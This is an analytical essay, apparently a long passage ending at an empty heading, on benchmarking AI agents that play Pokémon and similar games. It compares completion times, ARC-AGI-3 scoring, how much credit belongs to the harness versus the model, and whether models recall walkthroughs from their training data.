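| Run | Time | A person's time | Model's time divided by a person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon Blue, first run | 813 hours | About 26 hours | About 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon Blue, second run | About 406 hours | About 26 hours | About 16 |
| GPT-5.1, Pokémon Crystal | 108 hours | | About 3 |
| Four Gemini 4 Argon agents, Minecraft | 27 hours, or 109 hours of play across four characters | 45 hours | 0.6, or 2.4 counting all four |
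| Claude Opus 5 with ready-made tools, Minecraft | 3 hours 56 minutes | 45 hours | About 0.1 |

GPT-5.1 blundered much less in its run than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, a difference that a list of finished games would not show. The essay on Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated that the model took roughly 140 hours to earn three badges in an unfinished run, more than five times as long as a person needs for the whole game.

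Hours are a rough measure, however, because they depend on how fast the model produces text, and a team can divide them among its members. Human completion times can be odd too. The median player on HowLongToBeat takes 45 hours to finish Minecraft's main story, but the record for a random world is under seven minutes, and many people who play Minecraft spend most of their time building houses. Reasoning steps aren't comparable between harnesses either.

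ARC-AGI-3, the set of small unfamiliar games, avoids some of this by counting only actions that change the game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a completed level as

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²,

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the model used. A model that matches the baseline gets 100%. One that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs 100 where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. A level's score can't go above 115%.

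These games are forward-only too. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a model can restart its current level but can't undo a completed one. The restart counts as an action. Patience therefore works as it does in Pokémon, but the extra actions sharply lower the score. A model that finished every level with ten times the baseline's actions would get about 1% overall, so the very low scores at the test's launch don't mean that models could complete only that share of the levels.

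LessWrong user momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring formula penalizes anything below human level so heavily that it is close to a pass-or-fail test of matching the best humans. The baseline was demanding at launch, when it was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers 2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize now uses the median player among those who completed the level, but the objection to the squaring still has some merit. A model that improves from ten times the baseline number of moves to three times raises its score from 1% to 11%, though it has cut most of its wasted moves. Without squaring, its score would rise from 10% to 33%.

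Under ARC Prize's rules, the score also leaves out reasoning and tool calls between actions, so a model could write a copy of the game in code, try thousands of moves there, and then make only the good ones in the real game. This would be a kind of brute force, but it could also reasonably be called planning. It would carry over to jobs where a model can easily test its ideas before it acts.

Wasted actions don't always come from bad planning, either. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines ARC-AGI-3 scores, which resembles the dispute about Opus 4.6 and the switch. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that a model as efficient as a person may not have learned the same things or reasoned the same way. A poor score is therefore ambiguous, though a very good one at least rules out blundering. According to ARC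 Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in one of the two harnesses the foundation tried, a result that patience alone would not produce.

A comparison like this for Pokémon would have to count button presses for people and models between the same two points in the game. Pleines and colleagues' recordings of skilled players provide the human counts as far as Cerulean City, but Claude's published counts are in reasoning steps rather than button presses.

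## How much of a result belongs to the harness

Counting button presses would give two playthroughs a common measure, but it wouldn't show how much of the playing each model did itself. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue a year before Claude finished Red, and viewers disagreed about whether Google had the better model or Zhang had written the better harness.

Some notation makes the disagreement easier to follow. Let *s*(model, harness) be how far a model gets in a particular harness. Anyone who compared the two streams in spring 2025 saw only one number:

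*s*(Gemini, Zhang's) − *s*(Claude, Hershey's)

It is the sum of two differences:

[*s*(Gemini, Zhang's) − *s*(Claude, Zhang's)] + [*s*(Claude, Zhang's) − *s*(Claude, Hershey's)]

The first bracket is the model's contribution and the second is the harness's. Both include the result of Claude playing in Zhang's harness, but in June 2025 that run was still on Zhang's list of tentative plans. Without that run, the gap could have come entirely from the model, entirely from the harness, or from any mixture of the two.

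### What the tools do for the model

Each tool in a strong harness makes up for something that language models do badly.

| Tool | What it supplies | Weakness it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A map that fills in as the model explores | A text record of every tile the model has seen | The model forgets a building's layout once the screenshots have left its context window |
| Data on walkable tiles | Which tiles block the way, read from the game's memory | The model misreads the picture and walks into walls |
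| Path-finding | A full route to a chosen tile | The model can't find its way around obstacles, or forgets where it was going |
| Puzzle helper | A worked-out order of moves, such as for the boulders in Victory Road | The model loses track of several moving objects while it plays |
| Critic | A second opinion at regular intervals | The model doesn't notice that it is repeating itself |

Two path-finding tools can work very differently. A common method, breadth-first search, starts from the character's tile, lists every tile one step away, then every new tile one step from those, and continues until it reaches the target. Tracing the list backwards gives a shortest route. A few lines of ordinary code can do this instantly, but Zhang's first route-finder was a second copy of Gemini that carried out the search in writing, so the harness supplied the idea of searching and Gemini did the search.

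Hershey's navigator was simpler and walked Claude to any valid square on the screen. The screen shows only a small part of a large cave, so Claude still had to know roughly which way to go. A commenter on *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, an April 2025 essay, pointed out that Gemini's helper could plot a route to a tile halfway across the map, as long as Gemini had already explored the way there. A maze that took Claude all day might therefore take Gemini one or two turns to recross, and Gemini would be less likely to forget its plan on the way.

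Zhang defended the map by arguing that people naturally build one in their heads while they play, which language models can't yet do. The map may also have helped Gemini decide where to go next, because its blank areas showed what was left to explore. The stream kept running after Gemini won, and Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon. One viewer thought its complete map of the cave was now a hindrance, since no unexplored area was left to draw it toward the exit.

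Besides looking for loops, the critic suggested what to do next. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* explains that this "Walkthrough" came from Gemini's own training data and was often wrong or incomplete. Zhang considered feeding in a real walkthrough but decided against it to keep things fair.

### Why "twice as far" settled nothing

In April 2025, by the essay's estimate, Gemini 2.5 Pro had got nearly twice as far through the game as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on Google's AI Studio, wrote that the next best model had only three badges, "though with a different agent harness".

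Both harnesses gave the model advice on how to play, screenshots with information drawn on top, facts from the game's memory, a place to save text, some form of path-finding, automatic summaries and a critic. But Gemini got more detailed text labels and a text version of its map, and neither model was good at reading the screen. The essay, written by someone who had watched both streams, suggests that poor vision was probably the main obstacle for both models, so labels like these could matter a great deal.

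Zhang also kept changing his software during the run. Gemini got so confused by the maze on one floor of Rocket Hideout that he told it directly to stay there and solve it, but it left anyway. It got through with a route-finding helper that he added on 14 April. This is the clearest evidence from the spring of what a harness can do, because the model and the maze stayed the same. Claude had no such helper, and the hideout was one of the two places where its models got stuck until Opus 4.5.

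Zhang noted that Hershey had refined Claude's harness too, before its public stream began. Hershey told Engadget that he had spent "some ungodly number of hours tinkering" just to get early models out of the house, but said he had tried not to over-engineer the harness for the sake of winning. Viewers saw Zhang add help for Gemini during the stream but saw only the finished version of Claude's harness, which made Zhang look more like a cheat than he was. Zhang did give Gemini one specific hint, that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get the lift key because of a bug in the game.

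The action counts were also weaker evidence than they looked. Claude had picked up Flash, the move that lights dark caves, at about 118,000 actions and had made little progress in the roughly 500 hours since. Gemini's 68,000 actions were more than half of Claude's count when Claude got Flash, but only a third of Claude's later total, because Hershey left the stuck run going. Gemini's count was also too low, since Zhang's counter hadn't been running for about the first 48 hours.

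Luck also affects results. Gemini once failed the Safari Zone because its bag happened to be full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. The essay estimates that a rigorous comparison would take at least ten full playthroughs, perhaps a year of running, by which time the companies would have released new models.

Zhang agreed that the comparison was unsound. When a Reddit user asked why Gemini had been so much more successful, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion". The Decoder likewise reported in *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* that Gemini eventually won with significant technical support.

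One commenter thought this criticism attacked a straw man, because nobody had called the streams a rigorous test. He saw it as a win for any model to get so far with fairly light software and without being trained to play. He was right that it was an achievement, but Kilpatrick had compared Gemini with "the next best model", and the streams couldn't support a ranking.

*Research Notes* describes something closer to a fair test, in which a friend of the essay's writer ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the basic software that Hershey had published. His early impression was that Gemini was slightly better at recognising objects and clearly better at making itself a map, while Claude gave up on hopeless goals faster, though the differences were subtle. Without a refined harness, models from all three companies had trouble getting out of the hero's bedroom, the first room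 in the game. This is one person's impression from a few runs, but it suggests that in spring 2025 the second bracket was probably the larger one.

### Gemini with less help and Claude with different help

Gemini kept finishing games after Zhang took the tools away, which suggests that the harness was not responsible for most of its success. *Continual Harness* (Karten et al.) reports that after Blue, Gemini finished Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of the game, on hard mode, and then Crystal without losing a battle. Around March 2026 a Gemini model finished Blue again without the map, the ready-made route-finder, the boulder helper or the prepared data on walkable tiles. Claude's harness still marked walkable tiles then, so Gemini had less help than Claude in that respect.

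Zhang had removed ready-made answers to particular problems, but the model could still write and run Python code, so it could build its own route-finder. People had edited the harness by hand in the early runs, but by Crystal the model was doing much of this itself. It named its own strategies, wrote tables to work out the switches in puzzles, and saved tricks as routines it could reuse.

The later run also used a newer model, so its win doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have managed without the tools in 2025. In Rocket Hideout, it evidently couldn't. The newer model's ability to win without them is progress, but a table of milestones doesn't record it because both runs appear there as "finished".

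Hershey's changes to Claude's harness went in both directions.

| By the time of | Added or loosened | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Navigation across water with Surf and through side entrances to gatehouses; routes that avoid tiles which spin or teleport the character; a pause until a sliding character stops | |
| Opus 4.7 | Zooming in on part of the screen; saved screenshots; several button presses in one step, including in menus and conversations; looser limits on notes | The critic; hints that explained what was on the screen; some general advice on how to play |

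The first row comes from Hershey's list of changes, part of which Joshua Levine quoted on LessWrong. Hershey explains in the list that Claude could not tell when its navigator was about to step on a spinning tile, so the change partly fixed a fault in his own tool.

It's unclear whether Opus 4.7 had more help than Opus 4.6. The most important change may have been that Opus 4.7 could press several buttons in one step. Victory Road is full of wild Pokémon, and running from each one takes several presses, so this left more of the context window for the puzzles. But Opus 4.7 had no critic to notice when it was stuck in a loop.

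Viewers asked whether older models had played in the new harness, and apparently none had. Even if they had, a single number might not describe the harness's effect, because longer sequences of button presses could help Opus 4.7 but lead Opus 4.6 into more mistakes.

### Two Geminis in one harness

*Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a cleaner comparison from late 2025, in which Zhang ran both models on the same game at the same time in the same harness. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the Elite Four, the Champion and a hidden final boss called Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges.

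This time the second bracket is zero, so the gap comes from the models, apart from luck. It is large even though Zhang had spent months fitting earlier versions of the software to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which if anything should have favoured that model. Gemini 3 Pro was at least twice as fast, with estimates of up to eight times, though these are extrapolations because Gemini 2.5 Pro hadn't finished.

So the harness seems to explain most of the difference between Claude and Gemini in spring 2025, since the models were about equally strong but ran in unequal software. The model seems to explain most of the difference between the two Geminis that winter, which were a generation apart and ran in equivalent software.

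### The PokéAgent Challenge

A competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, tried to make such comparisons routine. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) explain in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that the public playthroughs used different games, harnesses and measures of success. They ask, for example, whether Gemini 3 Pro finishing a game in 173 hours was better than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road, a question nobody could answer.

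Their speedrunning track uses Pokémon Emerald, a later game for the Game Boy Advance, and stops at the first gym leader, Roxanne. The organisers divided this stretch into 15 milestones. An agent's score is the share it completes, and agents that complete all 15 are ranked by time. The game keeps running while the agent thinks, so slow reasoning makes its run longer. The agent sees the screen and gets a few facts about its team, such as levels and health, but it has to find puzzles, moving obstacles and items from the picture alone.

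To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, the organisers describe every entry by how the model receives the game state, what tools it has, how its memory works, what feedback it gets, and whether anyone trained it further for the task. They then ran five leading models in a single harness of their own and compared that harness with commercial coding harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

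| Player | Time to beat the first gym |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes |
| Average person | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best entry that relied on a language model in a harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | About 2 hours 24 minutes on average |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | From 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes |
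| Leading models with no harness | Never got there: effectively 0% of the milestones |

Without a harness (bottom row), the models wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations, and all of them scored about zero. These scores are too similar to rank the models, so removing the harness doesn't reveal their "true" ability.

Among the models that finished, the choice of model made a big difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5's quickest run took nearly three times as long as Gemini 3 Flash's average, and its slowest took almost nine times as long. GPT-5.2 came in between. These gaps partly reflect how fast each model produces text, because the clock keeps running while it does so. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest but needed more actions than Gemini 3 Pro. Using the same harness for every model doesn't make it neutral. The organisers, who included a Google DeepMind researcher, built it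 themselves, and software can unintentionally suit one company's models better than another's.

Claude also took more than three times as long in one run as in another, with the same model and harness, over a stretch that an average person finishes in an hour and a half. Seeing only one of those runs would have given a poor idea of the model.

The programming agents did badly, even though they ran on the same models that succeeded in the organisers' harness. They lost their way over thousands of decisions and often misjudged how far they had got. This misjudgment looks a lot like Claude's when it erased its notes on Mt. Moon because it thought it had already crossed.

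#### Trained specialists against general models

Twenty-two teams submitted valid entries to the speedrunning track, and six completed every milestone. The two fastest used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns one task by trial and error. The other four relied on language models in harnesses. Heatz, one of the two reinforcement learning teams, finished in less than half the time of the fastest language-model team.

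Heatz also used a language model, but to break the route into smaller goals and write a simple scripted program for each, rather than to play. The team trained neural networks to imitate the scripts, then let them improve by practising. The finished player made 1,608 decisions, while Deepest, which came fifth on time with a language model, needed only 649. The organisers' definition allows a decision to include several button presses, so these counts aren't a pure measure of efficiency, but they suggest that Heatz won more by acting quickly than by choosing well.

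Specialists also dominated the other track, in which agents fought competitive Pokémon battles against each other. No language model qualified for the final brackets. Teams that had built on the organisers' trained players took 13 of the 16 places, and independent programs that used training or search took the other three.

By February 2025, a small neural network had finished Pokémon Red. It was trained with rewards that its makers adjusted by hand, such as a bonus for exploring a gym that ended once the program had beaten it. Specialized programs like this one show what good play looks like and how far general models fall short of it, but not what a general model can do on a task for which nobody has trained a specialist. People test Claude and Gemini on the game to find that out.

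### Jev and the list of choices

In September 2026, Jev, a decision model that can't see, write or hold a conversation, finished Pokémon Red in under a week. It receives a list of options with some facts about each, picks the one it rates most likely to be best, and reports its confidence. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, compared this with the months chatbots had spent stuck on the same game.

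The comparison makes Jev look more capable than it was, because somebody else had to write the lists. Andrew Boyd, whose company Standard Agents sells a platform for building AI agents, ran the experiment with help from Claude Opus 5. According to TecnoAndroid's *Pokémon Rosso completato da un'IA con l'aiuto di Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 read the game's log whenever Jev got stuck and adjusted the options and facts that Jev received. The software's change log had 474 entries, nearly all of them an error and its fix, which is at least 67 changes a day for a run of less than a week.

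Jev's mistakes resembled Claude's. It tried 53 times to walk through the closed entrance to Lorelei's room, and it used the same cave ladder 124 times in ten minutes. Opus 5 reduced the repetition by cutting the text Jev saw by about two-thirds, replacing numbers with words, and slowing the pace from about one decision a second to one every six seconds. Viewers could make suggestions in a chat, and the useful ones were also added to Jev's options.

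Christian Mathiesen, of the software company Frigade, made a separate version that at first ran without such lists. Jev chose buttons directly and never left Pallet Town, where the game begins. Mathiesen then had his software read the game's memory and list the permitted actions, and Jev chose among them. On the project's page, *Jev plays Pokémon Red, live*, a character from the game explains that Jev "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". The line advertises Frigade's guides for software users, but it is a fair description.

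Most of the credit for Boyd's win probably belongs to the lists and to the model that kept repairing them. Replacing Jev with random choices and changing nothing else would test this. If the lists were good enough, random choices might also finish the game, but more slowly, since a player who loses in Pokémon keeps every badge. A scripted program called PokeBotBad, which used no model, completed Red in 1 hour 48 minutes in February 2017, and no person beat that time for almost a year.

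Jev's run may provide more evidence about Opus 5 than about Jev. Finding and fixing several hundred faults in a week is useful work, and much closer to what companies pay Claude for than steering a character around a cave.

### Astra's two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in the one with OpenAI's features for managing context. Because both scores are for the same model, the 37-point difference comes from what the software kept in the model's context as each game went on, not from progress in the model.

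The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other companies' models, and says it is not claiming that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

The difference in play may be smaller than the difference in scores suggests. Under the test's squared scoring, a model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%. If a harness helped it avoid those extra actions, its score would rise to nearly 100%. Astra's real results surely varied more from level to level, and it may have left some levels unfinished in the standard harness. But squared scoring will still exaggerate the effect of any harness feature that prevents wasted actions.

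The lower figure is better for ranking Astra against a rival, because OpenAI's features aren't available to every model, while the higher figure is better evidence of what a customer can get out of Astra with OpenAI's own tools.

### Agents at work have harnesses too

Some people who follow the streams think it is misguided to try to subtract the harness. A programmer who uses Claude Code is using a model inside a harness that searches files, runs tests and shortens the history when it gets too long. These people see no reason to care what a model can do alone if nobody is going to deploy it alone. Others answer that law exams and driving tests allow very little help, even though most lawyers will have colleagues. The counterargument is that a person without colleagues still has a memory, while a model without a harness may be more like a person with part of the brain switched off. The zero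 scores of some models in Emerald with no harness support this comparison.

Harnesses also change results on ordinary work. *Self-Harness* (2026) held the model fixed and let it propose small changes to its own harness based on records of its failures. The researchers kept a change only if it didn't lower the pass rate on either the tasks the model had learned from or a separate set. Pass rates rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. In one example, the original harness let the model stop before it had written the required answer file, and the edited one had it write the file and check it. The researchers studied only limited edits on fixed benchmarks, but a failure like that one plainly comes from the model and the harness together.

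Measuring a model and its harness together is reasonable if people would actually use that harness for the task. Gemini's first win is hard to interpret because Zhang added the helper for boulder puzzles specifically for Victory Road, where Gemini could solve them only occasionally without it. Someone who gives an agent a new kind of job can supply notes, a search tool and the ability to run code, but not a helper for a difficulty that nobody has met yet. In the PokéAgent results, the closest match to the model and harness that people use at work is a programming agent playing Emerald unaided, and it did poorly. Those models date from around the end of 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

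An agent can also write the missing helper itself, which moves the line between model and harness. In Karten and colleagues' *Continual Harness*, a separate call to a model periodically rereads the raw record and rewrites the instructions, helpers, saved routines and memory without restarting the game. Starting from almost nothing, this closed most of the gap to a harness that experts had built by hand, according to the summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). But Flash-Lite, a small Gemini model, stalled below 20% of the game. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* also describes a programming agent that writes its own tools as it works. With Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 77.4% of the problems in a standard coding test, while GPT-5-Nano, a much weaker model, did 68% worse when it tried to improve itself than when it didn't.

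A harness that a model builds for itself is therefore partly a measure of the model. When Karten and colleagues later ran their system on 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, 62% of its actions came from routines it had saved earlier. Deleting those routines to measure the model alone would have removed some of the model's best work.

The fairest way to compare models is probably to give them all the same small, published harness and let each one build its own tools. This would still understate what a model can do for a company that has already written good tools for the job, so a customer choosing between products would want a test with those tools.

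## Whether models reason through a game or recall it

Even a model that builds its own tools starts Pokémon Red with a large advantage, because its training data included text about the game. Fans have written walkthroughs, wikis and speedrunning guides that cover nearly every room, and the internet text that AI companies use for training almost certainly includes many of them. Researchers call this contamination. When a model gets through a maze, it may have worked out the route or recalled a description of it, and viewers can't easily tell which.

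People remember guides too, and a programmer who has read the manual does better work. But contamination matters because observers use the playthroughs to predict how well a model would do on a long task that nobody has written about, such as sorting out one company's accounts.

### What remembering a walkthrough does for a player

The exit from Cerulean City is behind a small tree on the east side. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes the much greater progress of Gemini's first run, compared with an early Claude's, simply to Gemini remembering that tree. This probably overstates the tree's importance, since Zhang's map and route-finder also helped, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did spend the end of its first run searching the city's southern wall. Later Claude models remembered the tree, the order of the story, and roughly where to find the hidden moves and some dungeon exits.

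Other recalled facts helped little. The essay lists among them a key on the fifth floor of Silph Co., which it calls the Secret Key. The Secret Key is actually in the Cinnabar mansion, so this is presumably the card key. Knowing the right floor would not have helped Opus 4.5 much, because it saw the card key and mistook it for a bystander. Opus 4.5 also left the gold teeth behind although it knew what they were for. That knowledge makes its later return for them look a little less like planning, since it may have remembered the chain of errands from a guide and only had to recognise when to carry it out.

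Models can be misled by what they recall from other versions of a game. In later Pokémon games, Pokémon Centers have red roofs and shops have blue ones. In the version being played, all of Cerulean's roofs are blue, and according to the essay every model at first mistakes the Pokémon Center there for the shop. Gemini searched so long for the tea because it recalled the item from a remake.

Guides describe the game room by room in words, so an instruction to push the boulder onto the switch helps only a player who can see the switch. The essay found that models had little or no built-in knowledge of how to solve individual puzzles. Memory therefore helps mostly with the order of tasks, the part of the game that looks most like long-range planning. It helps much less with walking and solving puzzles, where the models lost most of their time.

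Some harness builders rely on the model's memory of the game. The *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold* includes a checking step whose prompt instructs the model to mostly distrust its vision and seems to rank its trained knowledge of the game higher.

### Fable 5 and FireRed

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model had finished Pokémon FireRed "with a minimal, vision-only harness". According to the caption of Anthropic's time-lapse video, Claude had only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. The company wrote that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with more tools. Anthropic did not publish the harness or report the step count, cost or number of attempts.

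Opus 4.7 had finished Red only a month earlier, using a zoom tool and saved screenshots. If true, the claim answers much of the complaint that Claude's progress came from its harness. It doesn't rule out recall, since FireRed has the same towns as Red and nearly the same story.

*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes Qingze Hu's independent attempt to check the claim. Hu wrote a harness of about 800 lines that gave Fable 5 one screenshot and its own notes at each turn. The model could press buttons or rewrite the notes, and the harness compacted the history every 20 turns. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of FireRed and instructed the model in the prompt not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon.

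The run on 13 July 2026 stopped at 2,000 turns, after 6 hours 45 minutes, and cost $73.50. Fable 5 beat Brock for the first badge at turn 1,785, when the run had cost $65.40, and then moved on to Route 3, which leads to Mt. Moon. Hu was ready to publish this as a successful replication, then read the model's reasoning from start to finish.

At turn 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur as its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It also planned to go north to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" from the shop and take it back to the professor. The game had not yet mentioned any of this, and the shop clerk did not hand over the parcel until turn 219. On Route 3, the model recognised a boy from his opening line about shorts and tried to remember which Pokémon he had. The screen showed Chinese names throughout, but the model's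 notes and reasoning used the English names "Viridian" 304 times and "Pewter" 210 times.

The instruction to ignore what the model knew evidently didn't work, and probably couldn't have, because a model that ignored all its training couldn't recognise a health bar. However, Hu noticed that Fable 5 treated its memories as predictions and waited for the screen to confirm them. At turn 78 it expected the rival to take Charmander, and it went on once it saw this happen at turn 79.

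#### How much one hobbyist's run can show

This is a single run covering only the opening of the game, and Hu warns that another could be much faster or slower. Hu read summaries of the model's thinking, and even a full record may not match what happens inside the model. The parcel is still strong evidence of recall, because the model could not have got that name from the screen.

Hu writes that the game kept running while the model thought, but it probably stood still between turns. The in-game clock advanced only about 19 minutes in nearly seven hours, and Fable 5 was playing a game that, according to its prompt, moves only when it acts. This hardly matters in Pokémon, but it does affect the estimated cost of a full run. Hu scales up from those 19 minutes to a 25-hour game and gets tens of thousands of turns and a price in the low thousands of dollars, but the same ratio gives about 158,000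 turns and $5,800. Hu later estimates that the run covered about a tenth of the story, which would make a full run about 20,000 turns and $735.

The parcel also doesn't show how much time the model's memory saved. Fable 5 took about 700 turns, over a third of the run, to reach Pewter City after beating the trainers in Viridian Forest. Remembering the plot doesn't seem to have helped it much in finding its way out of the forest.

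Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did worse in the same harness. In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, Hu reports that it used 1,999 actions and got only midway through the forest, a point Fable 5 had reached at around action 700. K3 was presumably trained on many of the same guides, so a game's fame isn't enough to produce progress, though K3 may recall the guides less precisely.

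Hu also tried Fable 5 on a Chinese version of Pokémon Crystal, where it failed to cross the first road three times in 763 turns. Hu attributes this to the model remembering Crystal's region only coarsely. This is possible, but fans have documented Crystal thoroughly too. The obstacle was a line of ledges that the player can jump down but not climb, and knowing from a guide to go west doesn't help much in getting past them.

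The same thing happened in Pokémon Sapphire, which has a different region and story. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026), Hu reports that the model predicted a villain's ambush and a researcher's appearance in a wood before it went in. It won the first badge at about turn 1,110, about 675 turns sooner than in FireRed. Hu credits changes to the harness, which gave the model more freedom over its notes and let it press more buttons at once. Throughout the run, the model wrote in its notes that it was playing Pokémon Ruby, Sapphire's near-twin. It hedged on the name of the villains' team, which differs between the two games, but was confident about the order of events, as a player remembering the plot would be.

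### A game without a published guide

In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu describes giving Fable 5 a game it had probably not read about, in the same harness and with the same 2,000-turn limit. The game, Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, is a Spanish fan-made title, again in a Chinese translation, and Hu dates its release to January 2026. The player is a new recruit to the criminal gang that the hero fights in the official games.

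The run took 8 hours 43 minutes and cost $113.44. Fable 5 got to the middle of the prologue's first mission, which Hu estimates would take a person 40 to 60 minutes.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Time a person would need for the same progress | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text the model produced, in tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote that it was blocked | 264 | 905 |
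| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Share of screens that repeated | 8% | 11% |

At turn 456, Fable 5 faced a red-roofed building with a Poké Ball sign, said it looked like a Pokémon Center, and walked on in search of a warehouse. More than 1,100 turns later, a character gave it an errand to the chef in that Pokémon Center. The model wrote the errand down but went back to the base where it had started. By turn 1,968, it had gone in and out of the same rooms 17 times, and its notes still listed an unexplored staircase that might lead to the town.

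The model did some things well. After losing to a fellow recruit, it planned a rematch, trained and won. It worked out that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue water, and it kept a list of dead ends.

Hu attributes the trouble to turning pixels into a map, not to memory. But losing the Pokémon Center looks at least as much like a failure of note-keeping, since Fable 5 identified the building correctly and then had no usable record of where it was. Earlier Claude models similarly lost track of places in Pokémon Red, even though they had read the guides. They did have a fairly good idea of their next task, which gave them a direction to return to after getting lost.

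The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model's knowledge, because the games also differ. Hu concedes that the fan-made game opens in a warehouse maze much harder than FireRed's first town. Hu also says the model covered about 10% of FireRed's story and 1% of the fan-made game's, but that gap is partly because the fan-made game is two or three times as long. The threefold gap in human playing time is the better figure, though it rests on one person's estimate.

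The model also had some prior knowledge to draw on. Battles and menus work as they do in the official games, and the base is a building from FireRed, whose password doors Fable 5 recalled. The result is best read as the effect of removing the model's knowledge of the map and plot but not of the rules.

### Recall and deliberate training

A model could know a game well because the internet is full of guides, because its developer deliberately collected material about the game, or because its developer had it practise by playing. These would leave different traces, though people often lump them together. Reading teaches facts such as the name of the parcel, while practice might teach skills that no guide describes, such as judging how far to walk before turning.

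Hu proposes quizzing leading models on obscure facts about FireRed. If Claude, GPT and Gemini all knew the facts equally well, they would likely have learned them from public text, but if only Claude did, special training would be more plausible. The models would have to be of similar size, because larger models remember more detail. When Hu asked a small Qwen model about FireRed's starting Pokémon, it named three starters from two later regions. The quiz would not show whether a model had practiced the game, since practice could improve its play without teaching it more facts.

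Nobody outside the companies seems to know whether they trained their models on Pokémon. Hu looked for a first-hand statement about the FireRed run from any Anthropic employee and found none. Seth Karten, who led the PokéAgent Challenge, posted that month that training models to play games from vision alone "is not just limited to Anthropic". The post implies that Anthropic trained models this way, but Karten offered no evidence.

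Anthropic had a motive to train its models on Pokémon, since it advertises the game, though Hershey told Engadget in 2025 that he didn't know how useful the game would be as an internal benchmark. Opus 4.7's late win and gradual improvement suggest that Anthropic did not train it on Pokémon, but that argument applies less well to Fable 5, which finished FireRed with almost no tools within about a month of Opus 4.7's win. Fable 5 is also a more capable class of model, which may explain the result. Its failures on Crystal and the fan-made game are evidence against broad practice at Pokémon, but not against practice on FireRed itself. Deliberate training isn't needed to explain the observations so far, because reading the guides is enough to explain the parcel.

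#### What practice does for small models

Researchers have shown how much practice can raise a score. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Odysseus*, trained a small general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to play Super Mario Land, a 1989 Game Boy game in which Mario runs to the right, jumping over gaps and enemies. The model saw only the current screen and a description of the rules. At each turn *t* it earned a reward equal to the distance Mario moved forward,

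*r*ₜ = *x*ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ,

where *x*ₜ is Mario's horizontal position. A small separate network learned to estimate *V*, the total reward still to come from a given screen. In its simplest form, the training signal is then

*A*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γV*ₜ₊₁ − *V*ₜ,

where *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. A positive *A*ₜ means that the move turned out better than expected. Shi and colleagues reinforced those moves and discarded the rest, which made training more stable.

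On average over the first five levels, the trained model got about five times as far as GPT-5.4 and six times as far as it had before training. This doesn't show that it is more capable than GPT-5.4 in general.

Pokémon is harder to practise than Mario because no single number rises steadily as the player does well. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) trained agents from scratch to leave the hero's house, reach the tall grass and win the first battle. It reports that agents trained on Pokémon Red often repeat actions, open menus pointlessly or wander, and that several mechanisms had to be added to prevent this. Battles are easier to learn because people have recorded so many. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained models on more than a decade of human battle logs. But battles are only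 one part of the story game, and Claude got stuck in a different part.

### Whether practice at games carries over

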